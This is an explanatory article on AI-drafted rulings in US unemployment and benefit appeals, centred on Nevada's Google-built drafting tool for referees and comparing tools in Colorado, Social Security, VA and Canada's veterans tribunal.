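# Generative AI drafting of benefit and appeal determinations

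## How a benefit appeal is decided and where a language model enters

In generative AI drafting of benefit determinations, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes all or part of a proposed ruling on a person's claim to public benefits. The adjudicator, the official who decides the claim or appeal, then edits and signs this AI draft. Unemployment agencies often call their adjudicators referees, and in US disability hearings the adjudicators are administrative law judges.

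Much of the interest in AI drafts comes from unemployment insurance, which pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs involuntarily. US states run the program under federal conditions, including the Social Security Act's requirement that anyone denied a claim have the opportunity for a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. State procedures differ more in titles and deadlines than in structure. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appeals*, an overview of state laws, one person hears the first appeal, all but a few states add a second administrative stage, and every state then lets the case go to court. Nevada, which commissioned a drafting tool for its referees, follows this pattern.

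### A dispute about a phone call

In a hypothetical case, an employer dismisses a worker for missing two shifts. The employer says she gave no notice, but she testifies that she phoned in before each shift. Both sides agree that she was absent, so the appeal ruling depends on whether her absences were misconduct, which would disqualify her from benefits.

Misconduct has a narrower meaning in unemployment law than in ordinary speech, so a state may have to pay benefits to someone whose employer had good grounds to dismiss them. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Appeals Handbook* (2018) defines misconduct as a deliberate and unjustified violation of an employer's reasonable policy, or carelessness serious enough to show substantial disregard of the employer's interests. It must contain an element of wrongfulness. A worker who falls ill and promptly tells the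 employer has usually done nothing wrongful, but staying away without notice may be wrongful.

The Nevada Supreme Court's *Nevada Employment Security Department v. Nacheff* (1988) shows how much a worker's notice to the employer can matter. Krasimir Nacheff, a driver, missed nine working days in a row with what he described as a lung problem. He left a message on the first day but did not contact his employer on the next two. The court held that those two days without contact amounted to misconduct, and it saw no need to consider whether his supervisor's failure to return his later calls excused the rest of his absence.

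Referees routinely decide misconduct disputes. These disputes accounted for 277 of the 1,183 first-level decisions in November 2025, according to the State of Oregon's *5130* (2025), a monthly report on benefit appeals.

### From the first determination to the courts

The worker files her claim, and an adjudicator at the state agency makes the first determination. Much of this work is fact-finding. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, describing a federal research project on AI assistance for adjudicators, mention interviews with claimants and employers and requests for more information. Some claims need almost no fact-finding, but hers needs it because her account conflicts with her employer's. Suppose the adjudicator accepts the employer's account and denies the claim.

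In Nevada, the worker has 11 days from the mailing of the denial to appeal. A referee, who works for the agency but must be impartial, then holds a hearing, often by telephone and usually without lawyers. The referee questions the witnesses, lets each side cross-examine the other and accepts documents. Hearsay is admissible, and the referee decides how much weight to give it. Reviewers who grade these hearings expect an active inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011) makes the hearing officer responsible for getting complete and accurate facts. In the absence case, the referee should ask which number the worker called, who answered and whether anyone has a phone log. The ruling must rest on the record, which consists of the testimony, the documents and any transcript.

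The findings of fact come next in the ruling and state what the adjudicator has decided happened. A summary of testimony, such as "The claimant testified that she called her supervisor," only reports one party's version and does not count as a finding under the federal handbook. "The claimant called her supervisor before both shifts" is a finding because the referee is stating that she made the calls.

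To reach that answer, the referee has to judge credibility. If there is no reason to believe one witness over the other, the burden of proof decides the point. In a Nevada misconduct case, the employer carries that burden first and must meet it by the greater weight of the evidence. The worker has to respond only after the employer has made an initial showing. A referee who cannot tell whether the worker phoned should therefore not find that she failed to, and an employer with no other evidence of misconduct loses.

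The referee then applies the law to the findings. In a U.S. Department of Labor example, the conclusion that the claimant's absence was misconduct depends on findings that she had been absent, had been warned about attendance and had not given notice. If the evidence does not support the finding on notice, the conclusion loses part of its basis, even if the rest of the ruling is well written. The written ruling states the issue, the findings, the reasoning, the conclusions of law, the outcome and the right of further appeal.

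Referees decide appeals under time pressure. Under the federal rule reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), a state counts as substantially compliant if it issues at least 60 percent of first-level decisions within 30 days of the appeal and at least 80 percent within 45 days. Scheduling, hearing and writing all have to fit into that period, and a drafting tool is meant to shorten the writing.

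A party who loses before a Nevada referee can appeal to the Board of Review, which has three members representing labor, employers and the public. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes 612.515*, the Board must take an appeal if the referee reversed or modified the agency's determination, and may decline any other. The worker in the absence case lost at the first determination, so if the referee also rules against her, the Board can refuse to review her case. The referee's findings are then the ones that go to court.

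### Why the written reasons matter

The reasons in a ruling show the claimant what she can contest. Suppose the referee's stated reason for disbelieving a worker is that she could not say who took her call. If she did name the person, she can direct the Board to that part of the recording. A ruling that contains only a finding of misconduct gives her nothing so specific to answer, and she has only 11 days to appeal.

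The duty to give reasons also has a constitutional background. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about ending welfare payments, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the decision-maker should state the reasons for the determination and indicate the evidence behind it, but need not write a full opinion or make formal findings. Nevada requires more of its referees, whose decisions must state findings of fact and conclusions of law separately.

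A reviewing court largely relies on the agency's written findings for the facts. Nevada's *NRS 612.530* lets a party sue in district court within 11 days after the Board's decision becomes final. The court decides only questions of law and must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate. In a dispute about whether a claimant made a phone call, there might be enough evidence to uphold either finding.

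This is why lawyers for claimants worry about errors in AI drafts. In Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services pointed out that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. The article concluded that a court might be unable to overturn a decision based on a fact the AI had invented. That goes a little too far, since a finding with no support in the record should fail the substantial-evidence test. A wrong finding is harder to overturn when some of the testimony supports it.

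The absence case closely resembles a real one, *Clark County School District v. Bundley*, which the Nevada Supreme Court decided in 2006. The school district dismissed Harriet Bundley, a teacher, over her attendance, and at the hearing its case centered on three absences she had allegedly failed to report. Bundley testified that she had phoned on all three days, speaking once to the assistant principal and twice to the principal. The principal first testified that Bundley had not called, and later that she could not recall whether Bundley had. The referee believed the principal and denied benefits. The Board of Review considered the same evidence, believed Bundley and granted benefits.

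The court let the Board's finding about the phone calls stand because the Board was free to rely on Bundley's testimony. It sent the case back because neither the referee nor the Board had adequately considered whether eight unauthorized absences in about a month were excessive in themselves. The court could see this omission from the reasoning itself, but a mistaken judgment about who was telling the truth would have been much harder to detect or correct.

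In *Bundley*, the Board made its own judgment of Bundley's credibility from evidence given to someone else, and the Nevada Supreme Court deferred to it as an independent trier of fact. Working from a record is therefore not a defect in itself under Nevada law, which complicates the objection to AI drafting that only someone who heard the witnesses can properly decide. But the court's deference depends on the responsible officials having weighed the evidence.

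### Four jobs for a model

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, based on the text it has received and the patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Given a hearing transcript and an instruction, it can produce a complete ruling in the usual official style. It can also produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, an error known as hallucination.

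Developers often try to reduce such errors with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a database and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. Under the plan Gizmodo described, Nevada's database would hold the state's unemployment law and previous appeals cases. In the absence case, the search might find the misconduct statute and *Nacheff*, which could help the draft state the right legal test. But the search could not establish whether this worker phoned, because that evidence is in her own hearing record.

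"Using AI for appeals" can refer to any of four jobs, and a tool may do one or several of them.

| Job | What the model produces | A possible error in the absence case |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | A written text of the recorded hearing | "I did call" becomes "I didn't call" |
| Summarize | A shorter account of the testimony and documents | "I don't recall a call" becomes "there was no call" |
| Recommend an outcome | A view on who should win, called the outcome recommendation | The model recommends denial although the employer has not met its burden of proof |
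| Write the ruling | Findings, reasoning and conclusions in official form | The draft finds that she gave no notice and omits her testimony that she did |

Transcription and summary can change the evidence, though they look clerical. In *Bundley*, the principal's retreat from "she did not call" to "I cannot recall" helped explain why the employer had failed to prove its point, and a careless summary could omit it. Transcription also changes the procedure more than it seems to. The Nevada Revised Statutes (2021) require the state to keep a record of the testimony for six months but do not require a transcript unless someone seeks further review, so an ordinary appeal could end with a recording and a ruling but no written text of the hearing. Drafting from transcripts requires that text in every case, and any mistake in it reaches the draft.

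Recommending an outcome is hard to separate from writing the ruling, because the findings and conclusions in a full draft have to favor one side even if nobody asked for a recommendation. The order of work can matter. If the referee decides first and the model then writes up the decision, the referee has settled on an outcome before seeing any draft. Under Nevada's plan, the tool would instead analyze the transcript and documents and propose a result, and the referee would then sign or revise it. The Nevada Independent also described a ruling that needs the referee's sign-off.

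A model can also be used well before any hearing. WGMD's *Delaware Department of Labor Modernization to Bring Quicker, Easier Access to Benefits* reported that the department deployed a generative AI assistant from Google to speed up claim reviews. Zeichner and colleagues described a more modest prototype that sorted claims by whether they needed further fact-finding. Its designers meant it to support only the non-discretionary parts of an adjudicator's work.

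### Signing and deciding

A full AI draft gives the referee written findings before the referee has made any. The referee still edits and signs the decision, but may not be the one who makes it. That depends on how the referee uses the draft, and two known tendencies of human judgment could interfere with the referee's own decision.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgment, even when that answer is wrong. A referee who reads "the claimant gave no notice" in a draft before weighing the testimony may end up closer to that finding than she would have on her own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when a referee signs the draft without going back to the recording. A referee who checks the draft by replaying the whole hearing may still be influenced by its conclusion as she listens.

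A decision is de facto automated when a human formally signs it but a machine in practice determines the result. The ruling itself may not show this, because the claimant would receive the same document whether the referee agreed with the draft after an hour's thought or signed it unread.

Automation creep occurs when a tool meant to support decisions gradually comes to make them in practice. This can happen without anyone choosing automation. An agency might introduce drafts as a starting point, find that referees rarely change them, and assign each referee more cases on the assumption that review is quick, which leaves less time to make changes. Some earlier decision aids in public agencies changed in this way, but it is not yet known whether drafting tools will too.

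## Nevada's unemployment appeals tool

Nevada's employment department has worked with Google since 2023 on a tool that drafts rulings for unemployment referees, and the state approved a contract for it in August 2024. Since then, department officials have variously described the tool as a few months from launch, already in use and still in testing. In the latest detailed account, from March 2026, staff were testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether referees have started signing its drafts, how many rulings it has produced, how often referees change the outcome and whether claimants have complained.

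### The backlog and the contract

The department wanted the tool to help clear a backlog from the COVID-19 pandemic. Nevada depends heavily on hospitality and entertainment, and when public venues closed, unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered more kinds of workers. Gizmodo reported that claimants then applied to the wrong program, and that states paid wrong amounts or paid people who did not qualify. By 2023, when Christopher Sewell took charge of the department, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting.

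Sewell told Gizmodo that the department first discussed AI for these cases with Google during a sales call that year. Carl Stanfield, the department's head of information technology, said the work began in September 2023. Sewell was hesitant at first. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* (June 2024), he recalled "a couple of sleepless nights" after the decision but was confident the tool would work. By then, the state's chief information office had advised agencies to use "extreme caution" with AI tools that the state does not operate.

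The contract went before the state's Board of Examiners, which consists of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state. According to the contract summary in the board's August meeting packet (Nevada Board of Examiners, 2024), the department sought the contract because its appeals division had been behind since the pandemic and lacked the staff to handle both the backlog and current cases. The state would buy the Google service through a reseller, Carahsoft Technology Corporation, for up to $1,025,750 in federal money. Each quarter it would pay $229,937.50 for Google's development and support work and $26,500 for further support, so the maximum covers exactly four quarters. Because the department could buy under an existing statewide contract for cloud services, it did not solicit proposals, so no other supplier had to compete on the quality of its drafts.

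The price had risen to $2.6 million by March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that. This spending is slightly above the original maximum, so the state must have raised the limit or counted costs outside the first contract. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* reports that the department paid Google $1,383,838, but the state's own summary is the better source for the original price.

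### From the hearing to the signature

The process begins with a hearing on Zoom. Software transcribes the hearing, and the tool receives the transcript and the documents the parties submitted. It then retrieves relevant passages from Nevada's unemployment law and previous appeals. If those appeals contain errors, the tool could repeat them in new drafts.

Nevada planned to adapt an existing model rather than train a new one. A department spokesperson told Gizmodo that the state would use Vertex AI Studio, a Google cloud service for adapting models. In September 2024, a Google spokesperson said it was too early to know which model Nevada would use.

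The tool uses the transcript, the documents and the retrieved law to draft a decision that recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a state technology award, also mentions summaries of the case. Stanfield told Route Fifty that the draft takes about two minutes.

The referee then checks the draft's findings and the law it cites. When a referee disagrees with the draft and revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy. According to the award entry, referees' decisions and comments also help to refine the tool. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that two state workers would be involved in each case, though it described only the referee's role.

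Stanfield's main argument for this arrangement is that the referees took part in the hearing and so know what to look for. This gives them an advantage over a reviewer who sees only the papers. For example, a referee who remembers the worker naming the supervisor who took her call may notice that the draft leaves this out. Attending the hearing helps less with checking the law. Stanfield also expected the tool to reduce legal research and serve as a training aid, because it could find provisions a referee had never seen, and the referee would only have to verify that it had found the right one. But a referee who does not know an area of law can easily confirm that a cited provision exists and may still miss one that fits the case better.

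The investigations begin only when a referee disagrees with the draft, so they cannot reveal an error that the referee also missed. They might discourage disagreement if referees feel they have to defend each change, although this depends on whether the department examines the tool's work or the referee's. It is also unclear whether an investigation begins when a referee corrects a finding of fact but keeps the outcome.

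Matthew Dahl, a Yale doctoral student who has studied AI legal research tools, told Gizmodo that once a human has edited a model's recommendation, officials or a court may be unable to tell where an error began. The department could ease this problem by keeping each original draft, the passages the tool retrieved and the referee's edits.

Stanfield also described a governance committee that would check for hallucinations and bias, meeting weekly while developers adjusted the model and quarterly after launch. Quarterly meetings could reveal a recurring error, such as misreading one type of document, but by then the deadline to appeal would have passed for many of the claimants affected.

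### What the 90 percent standard measures

The department tested the tool on appeals that referees had already decided. According to The Nevada Independent, it sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in a case. Sewell said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought." Eighteen months earlier, after dozens of tests, he had told Gizmodo that Google had built a solid product.

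An experienced referee may recognize a wrong citation in the draft, but the draft gives no sign that the tool has overlooked a document. If the tool misses the phone log in the absence case, the draft may read as a complete account of a worker who gave no notice, and the referee will discover the omission only by remembering the log or going back to the documents.

The contract requires a 90 percent success rate. According to The Nevada Independent, this means state workers judge the decision correct nine times out of ten. The department wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher. The summary form for the Board of Examiners does not include an accuracy requirement.

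Under this standard, the state that bought the tool also evaluates it. State workers are a sensible choice because they know the law and the cases, but the result depends on their method. If they read the tool's decision before forming their own view, anchoring could raise the score. If they compare it with the original ruling, they measure agreement with an earlier referee, who may have been wrong. In *Bundley*, the referee and the Board of Review reached opposite conclusions from the same testimony. The reporting does not describe the department's method.

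"Correct" could also refer only to the outcome. Suppose the worker in the absence case did phone in before each shift, but had missed so many shifts without authorization that her absences were misconduct anyway. A draft that denies benefits because she gave no notice would still count as correct, since the outcome is right. But her ruling would contain a false finding that she never called, and a court might defer to that finding. The department's testers evidently looked at more than outcomes, since they noticed the wrong citations and the missing documents, but it is unclear whether the 90 percent includes drafts with such faults.

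A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show who bears the errors. At exactly 90 percent, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and those could be wrongful denials, which leave people without income, wrongful awards, or a mixture. If referees upheld the original determination in 70 of every 100 test cases, a tool that recommended upholding it whatever the evidence would agree with them 70 percent of the time. The score on cases where the determination should have been reversed would be more informative.

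The fewer the test cases, the less precisely they measure the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right in 45 of 50 cases, it would score 90 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. The department had run "dozens" of tests by September 2024, and The Nevada Independent's later report does not give the total or the tool's score.

The standard also includes no measure of how well referees do without the tool. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernization in Colorado and at the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human. Referees also make mistakes, so 90 percent might compare well with their record on the same cases. To find out, the department would need to have other referees decide those cases independently, and it would need to grade both sets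 of rulings the same way.

Critics in 2024 had little evidence about the tool itself and relied on tests of similar products. Dahl and his colleagues at Yale and Stanford found that commercial AI tools for legal research gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they also retrieved passages from legal databases. Retrieval therefore does not eliminate errors, but those rates are a poor estimate of Nevada's because the research tools had a different task and models have improved greatly since then.

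### Conflicting accounts of the tool's status

In May 2025, Route Fifty described the tool as already part of Nevada's appeals process. Stanfield said that work that once took referees hours now took five minutes, and the state estimated that the process was four times faster. In its award entry later that year, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation described a "successful implementation" and claimed to have cut decision turnaround time by up to 75 percent. But according to the March 2026 report in The Nevada Independent, referees were still writing their own decisions, and the new process would begin in the coming weeks.

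| Date | Source | Status of the tool | Backlog of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The Nevada Independent | Contract awaiting approval | More than 10,000 outstanding, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic |
| September 2024 | Gizmodo | Contract approved, launch expected within several months | Fewer than 5,000, down from more than 40,000 in 2023 |
| May 2025 | Route Fifty | In use | "Pretty much caught up" |
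| 2025 | Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation | Implemented | No figure |
| March 2026 | The Nevada Independent | In testing on old appeals, with use planned in the coming weeks | Pandemic backlog has subsided |

The March 2026 account is probably more reliable. Sewell was admitting to delays, which he had no obvious reason to invent, whereas the award entry was meant to win a prize. Referees may have tried the tool on live cases in 2025 before the department returned to testing, but none of these accounts mentions such a trial. Stanfield may also have been describing the intended process as though it were already running.

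If the department had tested the tool only on old appeals, no claimant had yet received a faster decision because of it, and the 75 percent figure would have to come from tests or a projection. The award entry is inconsistent about what the figure measures. In one place it is the reduction in turnaround time for decisions, which for a claimant includes the wait for a hearing, and in another the headline result is a shorter preparation time. The entry also claims that work that took days or weeks now takes minutes, a reduction of far more than 75 percent. The figure does match the "four times faster" estimate, since a process that is four times as fast takes 75 percent less time.

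The award entry cites timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice as outside proof. This looks like a mistake, because the federal deadlines for unemployment appeals come from the Department of Labor. The entry gives no timeliness figures that readers could use to check the claim. The Nevada department's estimate of review time also rose, from 3–5 minutes in 2025 to 10–30 minutes in 2026.

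The backlog figures are easier to reconcile. The June 2024 figure covers all outstanding appeals, many of them recent, while the September figure may count only overdue ones. TechSpot reported the 2023 peak of 40,000 as the current figure. By any of these counts, most of the backlog was gone before the contract began, so the tool cannot have cleared it. Stanfield nevertheless credited the project when he told Route Fifty that the department had almost caught up. Because the pandemic cases are largely gone, the argument for the tool now depends on whether it helps with ordinary appeals.

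### Critics, defenders and consent

Sewell has consistently described the tool as an aid to referees. He told The Nevada Independent that a human has to review everything the department does with AI. He said he wanted accurate drafts because eligible people should get their benefits and because the decisions may end up in court. Faster decisions would help claimants who are waiting for money. The department has shown that it will abandon an AI project. It dropped a plan to use AI for invoicing after deciding that the system had not delivered the promised benefits.

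Morgan Shah, director of community engagement at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants in these hearings, told Gizmodo that the department would get the expected time savings only if referees' checks were very cursory. Shah also worried that referees would feel encouraged to take shortcuts. Michele Evermore, a former Labor Department official, was also concerned about giving referees a ready-made recommendation while pressing them to clear cases. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a post on a Fordham law journal's website, argues that hasty approvals could add to the backlog because claimants would challenge the erroneous rulings. Asked about automation bias, a Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company works with customers to identify and address potential bias, but did not address the time pressure on referees.

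State senator Skip Daly, a Democrat from Sparks, has criticized the state's use of AI since before the contract. In 2024 he wanted the state to ban AI transcription of depositions. In 2026 he questioned how much time the tool would save once referees had checked its work. He worried more about habit, a concern close to automation creep: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The union for state workers, Local 4041 of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, said that AI should never replace the judgment and experience of public employees. It cited hallucinations and biased data, and asked for the highest standards in programs that determine eligibility for benefits.

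State senator Dina Neal, a Democrat from North Las Vegas, mainly objects that the department does not need a claimant's permission to put an appeal through the tool. She said the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge." *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, added that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that a program drafted their ruling.

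The department could argue that claimants don't need to consent to the tool because a referee decides every appeal. That argument depends on how well the referee reviews the draft, which claimants cannot observe. Telling claimants about the tool would be a smaller step than asking for their consent. A worker who knew that software had drafted her ruling could check whether it had missed one of her documents, a fault the department found in testing.

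Neal also objects to Google's access to state data. Appeals files can contain Social Security numbers, tax information, and health and family details. The department told Gizmodo that the contract bars Google from accessing personally identifiable information or using confidential data for other purposes. The data must also stay within the continental United States, and the state will control the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent and judged the platform secure. He was more concerned about how the department would use it, because reviewers might trust the output too much and the model could still hallucinate or show bias.

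The tool gets little oversight from outside the department. A 2024 policy from the Governor's Technology Office sets minimum rules for AI in state agencies, including a ban on using personal data without anonymizing it, but the office is generally not involved in the day-to-day work of agency projects. Neal sponsored a bill in 2025 that would have greatly expanded state oversight of AI. It failed, and Neal plans to introduce another in the 2027 session.

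## Other agencies' tools, from suggested questions to full drafts

Nevada's tool would write a whole ruling for a referee to sign. Most tools other agencies have described write much less. Colorado has tested a model that suggests questions for adjudicators to ask. The US Social Security Administration uses software to check rulings written by its staff for errors, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses machine learning to gather evidence and fill in parts of a memo. VA also has a system that writes and issues complete decisions on some survivors' claims without human involvement. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, but its record shows what can go wrong when nobody reads a decision before it is issued.

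| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's question-drafting tool | The worker's claim and the employer's response | Topics and questions for follow-up | Adjudicator |
| Social Security's Insight | A written disability decision and case data | Alerts about possible errors | Administrative law judge |
| Social Security's IMAGEN | Medical records | Clinical evidence, sorted and displayed | Disability adjudicator |
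| AI tools at Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board | Documents and draft text | Summaries, research and clearer wording | Board member |
| VA's Automated Decision Support | Service records and other claim evidence | Screens showing which requirements the veteran meets | Claims processor |
| VA's toxic exposure memos | Details of a veteran's exposure | A partly completed draft memo | Claims processor |
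| Nevada's appeals tool | Transcript, documents and retrieved law | A full draft ruling with a proposed outcome | Referee |
| VA's survivor-benefit automation | Application and death certificate | Decision, award and letter | Nobody, if the claim meets every rule |

### Colorado's suggested questions

Colorado's tool is used for the first determination, before any appeal. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and their answers become evidence. Researchers from Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) watched Colorado adjudicators at work and found that many kept their own lists of stock questions, which they pasted in and adapted to each claim. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool the lab then developed with the state and the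 U.S. Department of Labor. One coauthor is Amy Perez, the former Colorado official who commented on Nevada's tool.

The tool combines two language models. The first takes the worker's claim and the employer's response and lists topics to pursue, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. The second model turns these into questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. In the absence case, the tool might suggest asking the worker which number she called. It does not propose an outcome, but it can still affect one, because evidence such as a phone log may never reach the record if nobody asks for it.

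Claims data could not leave the state's secure computing environment, so the researchers needed models they could run inside it. They chose a small version of Meta's LLaMA-3 and trained it further on questions that experienced Colorado adjudicators had written and a larger model had cleaned up. Current models are far more capable, so the results below are weak evidence of what a newer tool could do.

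For the trial, eight adjudicators drafted questions for 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. The researchers randomly chose who would start with the tool, then switched each adjudicator's condition every week, which let them compare the same person's work with and without it. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

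Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing their origin. These included the trial drafts, questions the model had written alone, and the questionnaires Colorado had sent when the claims were live.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjudicators said it helped them finish easy claims faster, but on complex claims they spent the time saved on editing. They asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. The reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it.

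A less careful evaluation could have made the tool look like a success. All eight adjudicators called it useful, and half believed it saved them time. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the historical ones in 54 percent of comparisons, and the reverse in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool to the historical ones, by 56 percent to 26 percent. An agency that compared only new questionnaires with old ones would have credited the tool with an improvement that adjudicators also achieved without it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators may have improved on the historical questions because they were unusually skilled, worked without the pressure of a backlog, or took more care because they were in a trial.

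Some of the more favorable conclusions need caution. Magesh and colleagues write that the model alone "significantly outperformed" the historical questionnaires, but that comparison used only 90 pairs and missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also suggest that the tool may make decisions more consistent by helping less experienced adjudicators. The evidence for this comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers strongly preferred these two adjudicators' drafts when they had used the tool, but the researchers grouped adjudicators by their survey answers, not by their experience.

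The evidence on editing is more encouraging. Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions, so the edits were more than cosmetic. Magesh and colleagues therefore found no sign of automation bias, but they did not measure how often adjudicators caught serious errors. A bad question also usually does less damage than a false finding, because the adjudicator can ask another.

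The trial used old claims, so no worker or employer answered the new questionnaires, and the researchers could not test whether better questions led to more accurate decisions or fewer appeals. Colorado's labor department chose the participants. The trial included no claims that began with a dismissal, such as the one in the absence case.

Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* describes the project as a pilot and attributes the award to its commitment to evaluation. Arnold Ventures, which funded the project, is less careful in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, which refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado." The trial did not find that the tool sped up decisions.

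### Social Security's checks on written decisions

After hearing a disability case, an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration traditionally gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and returns it to the judge for review. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that staff can run a completed draft through software called Insight and receive alerts about roughly 30 kinds of possible quality issue. Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the text and compares them with data from the agency's case systems. For example, if a decision cites a regulation for claimants of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth.

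When Insight raises an alert, the writer or judge looks into it and decides what to do, and the judge issues the decision. Insight does not recommend an outcome or a particular correction. Staff who handle the next level of appeal also run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued.

These checks depend on the unusually rigid form of disability decisions. Social Security applies a five-step test in a fixed order, and its templates put each finding in a predictable place, where software can extract it more easily. Unemployment rulings also have standard parts, but misconduct cases have no comparable series of steps, so a similar checker might be harder to build.

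The agency first released Insight to volunteers among its appeals staff in early 2017. It found that the software did not slow their work, and most survey respondents considered the alerts accurate. The agency extended Insight to all adjudicative staff at the appeals level later that year and at the hearings level in late 2018. The Social Security Administration (2024) still listed it in an AI inventory as a way to fix problems before a case moves forward.

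Internal studies have linked Insight to better work and more efficient processing, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Colorado's adjudicators liked their tool, but it had no measurable effect on average quality or speed.

Social Security was more guarded with another model, which estimated each pending claim's chance of success. The agency generally moved likely awards up the queue so those claimants would get an answer sooner, but it did not show adjudicators the estimates, to avoid prejudicing them. Officials also reported that the model overestimated how many claims would succeed, so the estimates could have misled an adjudicator who saw them. Nevada's tool, by contrast, would include a proposed outcome in the text the referee edits.

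### Sorted evidence and summaries

Social Security has a separate tool for medical evidence called IMAGEN. According to *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, published by ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technologists, the tool converts the clinical text in health records into data and organizes medical visits, reports and lab results for display. This helps adjudicators find the relevant parts of a long file. Adjudicators still make the findings, but the tool can influence which evidence they notice.

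The federal Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) began investing in IMAGEN and a case-processing system in October 2024 and has committed about $1.98 million. TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* predicts that the project will make decisions faster and more accurate and could save thousands of work hours.

SSA staff also have a general chatbot, which the agency told them could help with summarizing and creating content, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). In spring 2025, an outside group, the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits, was wary of AI in disability cases and concluded in its *Phase One Report* (2025) that the determination process needed additional guardrails.

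Under a published rule, members of Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board, an independent tribunal, may use approved AI tools to find documents, create summaries, do research and make writing clearer. They may not let AI replace their judgment or "generate the reasoning that determines the outcome of a case." Someone must check any AI-generated information before the board uses it.

Nevada's tool would break the Canadian rule because it drafts the reasoning. AI could still affect a decision under the rule. An edit for readability, for example, could change "the claimant testified that she called" to "the claimant called," which turns testimony into a finding. The rule is a statement of policy and doesn't show how closely members follow it.

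### Evidence and memos for veterans' claims

Automated Decision Support, VA's best-known claims tool, comes closer to making findings. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* reports how Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, described it at a House Veterans' Affairs Committee hearing in spring 2026. The tool gathers evidence on a veteran's service, such as the dates and whether a Navy veteran came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. It then shows the claims processor which requirements the veteran has met.

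Devlin said the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim." But a processor who accepts the tool's answer on whether a ship came within 12 miles of a coast has let the tool settle a question of fact. A gap in the evidence could also contribute to a denial. Sandra Flint, another VA official, answered this concern by saying that processors can find whatever the tool is missing, but that protects veterans only if processors do so.

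Democrats at the hearing argued that errors were increasing. Devlin reported an accuracy rate of more than 94 percent, the highest in two years, but Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that this was the share of individual issues decided correctly. Only 83.31 percent of whole claims were free of error. Both figures can be true because a claim can contain several issues. If a claim had three issues, each with an independent 94 percent chance of being decided correctly, all three would be correct about 83 percent of the time.

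Flint said the issue-level rate shows VA more precisely where the problems are. The claim-level rate is more useful to a veteran who wants to know whether the decision contains a mistake. Neither rate shows how the AI tool affects errors, because neither compares claims processed with and without it.

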